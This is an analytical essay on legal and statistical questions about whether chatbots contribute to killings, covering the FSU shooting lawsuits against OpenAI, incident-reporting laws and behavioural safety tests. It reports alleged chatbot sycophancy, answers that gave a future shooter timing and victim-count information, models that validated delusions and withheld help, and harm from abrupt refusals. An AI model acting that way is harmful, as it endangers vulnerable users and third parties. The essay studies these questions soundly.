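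These cases therefore give chatbot companies some strong legal defences, but the courts did not find that the words had no effect. The cases also don't help plaintiffs much in proving causation, because Carter was a person who knew what Roy was about to do and wanted him to do it.

### Garcia and the first chatbot rulings

In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let a mother proceed with most of her claims against Google and Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. Conway was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also allowed claims that the app was a defective product, as long as they concerned its design and not the ideas in its output. The companies settled the suit in January 2026.

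The ruling weakened, at least for a time, the defence that had defeated the parents in *Waller*. Because the judge was deciding a motion to dismiss, the ruling wasn't a finding about cause. A trial judge's ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a chatbot's words caused a killing. In April 2026 a federal judge let Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate proceed against OpenAI, but that ruling was about whether the suit could run at the same time as his mother's case in state court. The judge allowed it because there was "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the dispute, according to the case history in Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025).

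### What the Florida State complaints allege

At least four people have sued OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died, filed *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) in May. Elizabeth Mall, an injured bystander, filed *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) in July, and Madison Askins brought a similar suit, *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation*. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reported another in August. The plaintiffs' accounts of the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT are allegations, and the accused, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty.

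Joshi's complaint draws on chat logs that Florida police obtained. It alleges that over several months Ikner told ChatGPT that he was lonely and depressed and had been bullied. ChatGPT allegedly flattered him, helped with his homework and gave him dating advice. It also allegedly advised him to see a therapist, but gave him a suicide hotline only twice in reply to his many questions about suicide. Ikner allegedly discussed Nazism and terrorism with ChatGPT, as well as earlier school shootings in the month before the attack, and ChatGPT allegedly explained how to use the guns he had photographed.

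Some of the exchanges it quotes are more specific. Ikner allegedly asked how many victims a school shooting needs to get national attention. ChatGPT's reply began "There's no official threshold" and gave rough figures. He allegedly asked when the student union was busiest, and ChatGPT told him. According to both complaints, he asked on the day of the shooting what would happen if there were a shooting at the university, and then what would happen to the shooter. ChatGPT allegedly described the news coverage, the vigils and the likely legal process.

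The two complaints quote the answer about a shooting at the university differently. Both versions open with the same two sentences, but Joshi's continues with a summary, while Mall's is longer and more conversational and ends with an offer of "a breakdown of how it would play out specifically in Florida". ChatGPT may have answered twice, or one complaint may have condensed the reply and kept the quotation marks, and it is impossible to tell which without the log. The difference matters because an unprompted offer to continue is better evidence of encouragement than a summary of how the news works.

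Neither complaint quotes Ikner as saying that he planned to attack anyone, or ChatGPT as urging him to. According to *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting* (Martin, 2026), prosecutors say ChatGPT advised him which place and time would allow for the most potential victims. But in the exchange that the complaints quote, he asks only when a building is busiest. Unless there are other messages, prosecutors have added his alleged purpose to their account of his question. The quoted lines are a record without stated intent, although they are far more alarming than four months of complaints about a neighbour.

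That creates a difficulty for Mall. Her aiding and abetting claim alleges that OpenAI had "actual knowledge" of Ikner's intention from his chats, or was wilfully blind to it. Elsewhere she alleges that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots". If ChatGPT missed the pattern, it didn't identify his intention, and it's not clear that information a chatbot processes counts as its company's knowledge.

### Would the attack have failed without ChatGPT?

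Mall alleges that without ChatGPT's help Ikner "would have been unable to carry out" the attack. This is the strongest form of but-for claim, and the details in the complaints don't support it well. Both complaints allege that ChatGPT explained how to operate one of his guns shortly before the attack, but that this gun failed to fire and he used another. The last-minute explanation therefore seems to have contributed little to anyone's injuries. ChatGPT had allegedly told him about the second gun too, but he might have learned the same things elsewhere.

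Ikner might also have known when the student union was busy, since he was a student there. But suppose he didn't, and chose his time because of ChatGPT's answer. Joshi is suing over the death of one man, Chabba, a food-service executive from South Carolina who was on campus for work that day. If the attack had come on another day, others might have died and Chabba might have lived. The answer could therefore be a but-for cause of his death even if Ikner would have attacked the university anyway. A red light that delayed Ikner's car could also be a but-for cause, which is why courts require proximate cause as well. Unlike the red light, information about when a building is full increases the number of people an attacker can hurt.

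Joshi also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner's delusions and helped convince him that violence can be necessary for change. This claim is the more important one if Ikner had no settled plan before the conversations, but the complaint gives much less evidence for it. The replies it quotes at length are about news coverage and busy hours, not delusions. A full log of the conversations might contain better evidence.

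Both complaints blame sycophancy, and Mall cites the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for being too flattering. OpenAI released that update on 25 April 2025, eight days after the shooting, so it can't have affected Ikner. The update shows that a company can change how much its chatbot flatters people. An earlier version may have flattered Ikner, but showing that would require separate evidence.

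Product law helps a causal inquiry in one way: plaintiffs usually have to describe a safer design, which can then be compared with the actual one. Mall lists 16 safeguards, from stricter instructions about weapons to human review, and each implies a different account of what would have happened. If the chatbot had refused to discuss guns, Ikner might have turned to a search engine, while a human reviewer might have called the police. Mall says the safeguards "could have reduced or prevented" the harm, but at trial she would have to show that at least one of them probably would have prevented it.

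### OpenAI's motions and the state's cases

OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss three of the suits. It argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It had already made arguments about foreseeability, duty and free speech, and Joshi disputes the free speech argument. No ruling on the motions had been reported by early December 2026.

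Separately, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, saying, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," as The Decoder reported in *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*. A state investigation was still under way in September, when he called for new penalties for chatbot companies, Rohrer (2026) reported in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*.

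Even a person who had typed ChatGPT's replies would be guilty of assisting the killings only if prosecutors could prove a criminal state of mind, and knowing when a building is busy doesn't amount to one. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the killings depended on the help, so a conviction for assisting a crime can leave the but-for question open.

On 1 June the state also filed a civil suit, Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026). It alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot helped users plan multiple killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In September a federal judge sent the suit back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Later that month Attorney General Uthmeier asked in the same suit for a halt to OpenAI's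 development work, according to WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026). The claims rest on consumer-protection law, so the central question is whether OpenAI misled its customers, and the state might win without showing that a different chatbot would have prevented any of the killings.

Ikner faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. The court has moved his trial from October 2026 to 8 June 2027, partly because the defence is still working on questions about his mental status, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*. The jury will have to decide what he did and his state of mind, but it can convict or acquit him without deciding whether ChatGPT influenced him. The trial may still make more of the log public.

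### What would the police have done?

"Failure to warn" can mean two different things in these suits. In two failure-to-warn counts, Mall alleges that OpenAI should have told the public about ChatGPT's dangers, for example that it might help violent users. Causation then depends on what people would have done after reading the warning. It's hard to believe that it would have deterred a man who was planning a shooting. A relative might have paid more attention to his chats, but Mall would need evidence that someone would have.

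The other meaning is that OpenAI should have alerted the police. If the company had a duty to do so, a court would ask whether a report would have led the police to stop Ikner in time, assuming the chatbot had given the same replies.

The date of the imagined report matters a great deal. A month before the attack, the police would have had plenty of time to act, but perhaps only a student's questions about past shootings as evidence. On the day itself, his alleged questions were much more alarming, but some came minutes before he opened fire. Suppose an early report had a 60 per cent chance of leading to a visit, and a visit had a 50 per cent chance of stopping him. The early report would then have had a 30 per cent chance of preventing the attack. Suppose a report on the day had only a 10 per cent chance of reaching officers in time, but a 90 per cent chance of stopping him if it did. That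 report would have had a 9 per cent chance of preventing the attack. Both chances are below 50 per cent, so on these invented figures the plaintiffs would lose either way, although the early report would have been well worth making.

Figures on the effect of reporting a possible attacker to the police should be easier to find than figures on the effect of a chatbot's words, because police forces receive many such reports and researchers could check how often officers visit, what they find and what they do next. The effect of a report also depends on local facts. Florida law lets the police ask a judge to remove guns from a dangerous person, but Joshi alleges that these guns belonged to Ikner's stepmother, so an officer might have had to persuade her to lock them up.

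### Reading a verdict or a settlement

If a jury finds for a family, the verdict form may show whether the jurors answered a separate question on legal cause. A "yes" would mean they thought it more likely than not that the company's conduct contributed substantially to that one death. The conduct might be the chatbot's replies, the company's failure to make a report to the police, or both, and a general verdict wouldn't distinguish them. In some cases jurors also divide fault into percentages. A finding that a company was 20 per cent at fault describes its share of the blame, not the probability that its words caused the death.

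A verdict for the company also doesn't necessarily mean that the jurors thought the chatbot played no part in the violence. They may never consider causation if they decide that the company wasn't careless, and jurors who do consider it must find for the company even if they think there is a 45 per cent chance that the chatbot's words were a cause.

Adding up verdicts also wouldn't show how many deaths chatbots contributed to. If a hundred families each had a case with a 60 per cent probability of causation, juries that judged the evidence perfectly would find for all hundred, although the chatbot would have contributed to only about 60 of the deaths. At 40 per cent, they would find for none, although it would have contributed to about 40.

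Settlements reveal even less. Suppose a company thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of losing $50 million at trial and would spend $5 million on lawyers. Its expected cost is $15 million, so settling for $12 million makes financial sense even though it expects to win. It might pay more to keep a chat log or its staff's messages out of open court. A family might accept less because it needs the money or can't face a trial. Because the sum depends on all of this, an outsider can't infer from it what either side believed about the cause of the death.

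## What counts as evidence that a chatbot is safe

No court appears to have found that a chatbot caused a killing, so a company could truthfully say there is no confirmed case of its chatbot doing so. How reassuring that is depends on the chance that someone would have confirmed a case if one had occurred.

### No confirmed cases

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and nobody confirms a case of it leading a user to kill someone in a year. If the chatbot led a share p of its users to kill, the chance of seeing no cases among n users would be about e^(−np), which falls to 5 per cent when np is 3. This gives the *rule of three*: with no events among n people, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. For 10 million users, the limit is about 0.3 per million, or three killings in that year.

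That assumes the company would have learned of every case. If it had a 10 per cent chance of detecting each one, finding none among 10 million users is no more informative than finding none among 1 million with perfect detection. The limit rises to 3 per million, or 30 killings. The American homicide rate is roughly 50 per million people a year, so we would expect about 500 killings by 10 million users anyway. Even with no confirmed case, the chatbot could have contributed to anywhere from none to 6 per cent of them.

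The upper limit on the number of killings is 3 divided by the chance of detection, however many users the chatbot has. With 800 million users and the same chance of detection, the limit on the rate falls to about 0.04 per million users, but that still allows for 30 killings.

The chance of confirming a case may be lower than 10 per cent. Someone has to discover that the killer used the chatbot, obtain the log and conclude that the replies contributed. If the chances of those steps are 50, 40 and 50 per cent, the overall chance is 10 per cent. But most assessments of a single killing conclude only that a contribution was "possible". If only one contribution in a hundred could be proved from a log, the overall chance would fall to 0.2 per cent and the limit would rise to 1,500 killings. That is three times as many as we would expect 10 million users to commit, so the lack of confirmed cases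 could not rule out that the chatbot contributed to all of them.

A company could make a stronger claim by counting killings instead of users. Suppose outside assessors read the complete logs of 200 users who had killed someone, and judged that the chatbot had contributed to none of the killings. If the assessors would have recognised a real contribution half the time, the limit would be 3/100, or 3 per cent of such killings. That limit depends on the assessors' detection rate, which is hard to check because nobody knows whether the chatbot contributed in any of the 200 cases.

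### Reports, signals and findings

Critics of a company can make the opposite mistake by counting every violent user as an incident. By that method, the chatbot with 10 million users would have about 500 incidents a year even if it had no effect on anyone. If it talked 100 people out of killing, the count would still be 400. The count would also double if the number of users doubled.

Researchers sometimes treat news reports as settled facts too. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues collected 18 reported cases and wrote that chatbots had "demonstrably contributed" to severe harm in them. Their review of such harms also mentions Jaswant Singh Chail's plot to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot did encourage Chail, but he had bought his crossbow before he joined the app.

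Drug regulators use unproven reports to decide what to investigate. A doctor who suspects that a drug harmed a patient can report the suspicion without proving it. Analysts then search the reports for a *signal*, a pattern that deserves investigation. One common method is to compare the share of reports that mention a particular reaction across different drugs. If rashes make up 4 per cent of the reports about one drug and 1 per cent of the reports about all the others, the analysts look more closely. Only a further study, usually with a comparison group, can show that the drug causes rashes.

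A register of chatbot incidents could use the same method. Suppose it holds 400 reports about one chatbot, 24 of them involving violence towards other people, and 1,600 reports about other chatbots, 32 of them violent. The violent shares are 6 and 2 per cent, so the first chatbot's is three times as high. That is a signal, but it might not mean that the chatbot causes more violence. A famous killing may have prompted people to report violence they would not otherwise have reported. The company may also have fixed an unrelated problem. If that removed 200 non-violent reports, the violent share would double to 12 per cent with no additional attacks.

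To be useful, each entry in such a register would have to separate what someone alleges, what investigators have verified and what assessors have concluded about cause. Assessors would also have to state their comparison condition. The register should merge duplicates so that the 37 lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge don't look like 37 incidents. It would need the model version and the dates of the conversations, and companies would have to supply the number of people using each version. It should also accept reports that a chatbot talked someone out of violence. These would be just as unproven as the reports of harm, but without them the register could only provide evidence against chatbots.

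### What the law requires companies to report

Governments have begun to require incident reports from AI companies, but the rules differ greatly in which deaths they cover.

The European Union's AI Act counts a death as a serious incident if an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" it. Under Article 73 of the Act, a company must report a death as soon as it suspects a causal link, and within ten days of learning of the incident. Suspicion is a much weaker standard than the one in a civil trial.

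The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines a causal link with a but-for test. The link exists if, without the incident, "the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred", or probably would not have. Because of the words "in its concrete form", a chatbot that influenced only the timing of a killing might meet the test. Indirect effects count too, for example when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses a harmful treatment. But none of the Commission's examples involves someone who commits a crime. The guidance also limits the reporting duty to intended uses and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and a company could argue that a killing is neither.

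Article 73 will seldom apply to an ordinary chatbot, because it covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or policing. It is also not in force yet. According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, the duty starts in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies that sign it must report a death within ten days if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model led to it, even indirectly. A single killing by a user can therefore be reportable. The first report describes the chain of events and the model's involvement. Later the company must analyse which outputs contributed and what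 prompted them, and add any related near misses it has detected. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so nobody should cite one as a finding of cause.

The American state laws are much narrower. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident, or to a billion dollars of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. If a man shot 60 people after a chatbot had encouraged him for months, the company would not have to report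 it under this definition.

Some other critical safety incidents, such as a "loss of control" of a model that causes a death, have no minimum number of victims. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it would be a stretch to apply it to a chatbot that flatters a user much as its makers designed it to. California also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, so legislators in effect chose to compare chatbots with search engines.

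New York's RAISE Act has the same definition. Companies have 72 hours to report once they have grounds for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). California allows 15 days and requires a report only when an incident has definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

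| Rule | Link that triggers a report | Deadline | Does one killing by a user count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suspected, direct or indirect | 10 days | Only if the system is high-risk |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Suspected with reasonable likelihood, direct or indirect | 10 days | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Material contribution to a catastrophe that has occurred | 15 days | No |
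| New York RAISE Act | The same, or a reasonable belief that it has occurred | 72 hours | No |

The last two rows show only the catastrophic-risk category, so a company could truthfully say it had no critical safety incidents in a year when its chatbot encouraged several users who went on to kill. From 2027, California will publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed.

### What behavioural tests add

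Researchers can test a chatbot on simulated users without waiting for anyone to get hurt. In a 2026 test, Aquilina and colleagues found large differences in how often chatbots confirmed delusions. They also measured whether the chatbots tried to get help for the user. Each simulated user appeared in two versions of a conversation, equally distressed in both but deluded in only one. In the last four turns, the user talked about self-harm, suicide or harming someone else.

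OLMo-3-7B, a small model, directed the user to help at least once during those turns in 66 per cent of the ordinary conversations, but in only 22 per cent of the delusional ones. For Qwen3-30B the figures were 37 and 11 per cent. When the researchers had these models rate the user's distress before replying, the ratings were nearly the same in both versions, so a failure to detect the danger doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better. They offered help more often when the user was deluded, and the researchers recorded no replies from them that enabled harm.

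The test is better evidence that some models are unsafe than that others are safe. Each model had about 90 delusional conversations under the standard instructions, based on 30 characters and three rates of escalation. If a model had no failures in 90 conversations, the rule of three puts the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its failure rate at 3.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that about 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If each had one such conversation, a 3.3 per cent failure rate would affect more than 18,000 people a week.

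Aquilina and colleagues tested models with characters whose delusions were about spiritual missions, conscious machines or emotional dependence on a chatbot. They didn't test delusions of persecution, the kind at issue in Stein-Erik Soelberg's case, so a model that passed could still give replies that support a man's belief that his neighbour is spying on him.

A more basic limit is that the characters became more distressed on a schedule. They reacted to what the chatbot wrote, but no reply, however good or bad, could have calmed them down or pushed them into a crisis early. Aquilina and colleagues say that finding out whether such replies make psychosis worse would require studies of real patients.

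Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran a larger simulation, with 2,160 scenarios based on their 18 cases, including some about homicide. A language model rated 37 per cent of the replies from four chatbots as making the situation worse. These ratings are predictions of whether each reply made harm more likely, not measurements of what happened to a real person. For context, the model was given only a description of the scenario, not the earlier conversation.

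In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), the psychiatrists Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. A calm person and someone close to a crisis can write much the same thing, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. They also argue that most tests are far too short, since harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges. In an OpenAI evaluation published in October 2025, an earlier version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies about suicide and self-harm as conversations grew longer.

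Morrin and colleagues suggest asking real people, after a short conversation with a chatbot, how certain they feel about a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how strongly they want to continue the conversation. Researchers could then track the participants' sleep and behaviour. This would at least measure changes in a person, though not violence.

### Studies that would settle more

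Companies often change their safeguards, and each change could be an experiment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and respond more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs. If a company gives such a safeguard to randomly chosen accounts first and adds the rest over three months, the accounts still waiting can be fairly compared with those that already have it.

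Killings would be too rare to measure in a trial that delays a safeguard for some users, but psychiatric emergencies might not be. Suppose 50 users in 100,000 have one each year and the safeguard prevents a fifth of them. With a three-month delay, researchers would need about 2.8 million users in each group, which the largest companies have. A positive result would show only that the safeguard reduces psychiatric emergencies, and some users might switch to another chatbot during the trial.

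Counting those emergencies requires connecting chat accounts to hospital records. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases, invite patients to donate their transcripts, and link the transcripts to later admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. Researchers could add arrests and convictions. The main weakness is that people choose whether to take part, and a man who believes that his mother is spying on him is unlikely to let strangers read his messages.

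Chat logs suit a case-control study, which compares violent patients with similar patients who hurt nobody. The logs date from before the violence, so hindsight can't distort them as it distorts a relative's memory. But while police can often get a killer's log with a warrant, nobody can seize the logs of people who complained about a neighbour and did nothing. Without those comparison logs, researchers couldn't tell whether the killer's log was unusual. Companies would have to help find suitable comparison users and ask for their consent.

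All these designs depend on keeping the evidence. Under the Commission's draft guidance, which applies only to high-risk systems, companies should not modify log files or make other changes that would interfere with finding the cause of an incident before they have told the authorities. Besides the logs, researchers need the original model and its settings to replay a conversation properly, so companies that retire a model should keep a working copy for as long as anyone might need to investigate it. Independent researchers should also be able to run their own searches and publish what they find without the company's approval.

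### Privacy and ethical objections

Linking chatbot conversations to police or hospital records could expose things people would tell nobody else. Morrin and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, storing names separately and keeping the data in secure research facilities with strict access controls. Those precautions help, but conversations are harder to anonymise than blood tests. A man who complains about his neighbour may give the neighbour's name, job and medical history, which the neighbour never agreed to share. The company could use software to score the messages on its own systems and release only the scores, but people would still have to read a sample to check them, because software can make mistakes, as Gemini did when labelling violent messages.

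People might also stop confiding in chatbots if they thought researchers or the police could be reading. Some would lose a source of comfort, and those with violent plans would learn to hide them. The best response is to separate research from policing, by law if possible, so that taking part in a study can't lead to an arrest. But a researcher might still open a transcript and find plans for an attack next week. A study would need a rule for such cases, and participants should know it before they agree to take part.

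Delaying a safeguard for half the users is wrong if there is already good evidence that it saves lives. Often there isn't, and a safeguard can do harm. For example, many chatbots respond to talk of suicide with an abrupt refusal. Morrin and colleagues point out that patients tend to do worse when psychotherapy ends prematurely, and that a dropped call to a crisis line can interrupt someone who was calming down. They argue only that nobody should assume refusals are harmless, not that refusals have the same effect. When a safeguard's effect is unknown and the company can't reach everyone on the same day anyway, choosing at random who gets it first seems fairer than choosing by convenience.

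### Acting before anyone has proved the cause

Legislators are acting before such studies are done. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in American states this year. California's governor signed laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One California law is named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*).

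The case for acting now is that deaths are irreversible and proof may never come, because a real increase in killings could easily go unnoticed in national statistics. Companies also know far more than anyone else about what their chatbots write, and waiting for proof rewards those that don't look for it. OpenAI itself acts on suspicion. It says it is working to apply stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, "even if their chats show no signs of violent intent".

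Opponents reply that precautions can also harm people, most clearly when companies report users to the police. Suppose 500 of 10 million users will go on to kill, and software identifies 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It would flag 400 future killers and about 10,000 harmless people. Real software would do worse, because many killers never mention their plans. A police visit can frighten a deluded person into the confrontation it was meant to prevent. OpenAI has published no breakdown of its 200-odd referrals in the third quarter of 2026, so outsiders can't tell how many were false alarms.

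Restrictions on content have less visible drawbacks. OpenAI's limits on reconstructing past attacks apply regardless of a user's age or reason for asking, so they also affect historians and people who plan school security. And if chatbots sometimes calm people down, a rule that drives lonely or angry users away could increase violence. Nobody knows how large that effect is or how many killings chatbots contribute to.

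It makes more sense to ask for stronger evidence when a mistake would do more damage, though both sides tend to argue as if one standard of proof should apply to every precaution. Suppose a change has a 20 per cent chance of preventing ten killings a year and otherwise does nothing, so that on average it would save two lives a year. If it only makes a chatbot less willing to agree that someone's mother is a spy, the change is worth making now, since it would harm hardly anyone. But a 20 per cent chance is a poor justification for a change that sends police to the homes of 10,000 innocent people.
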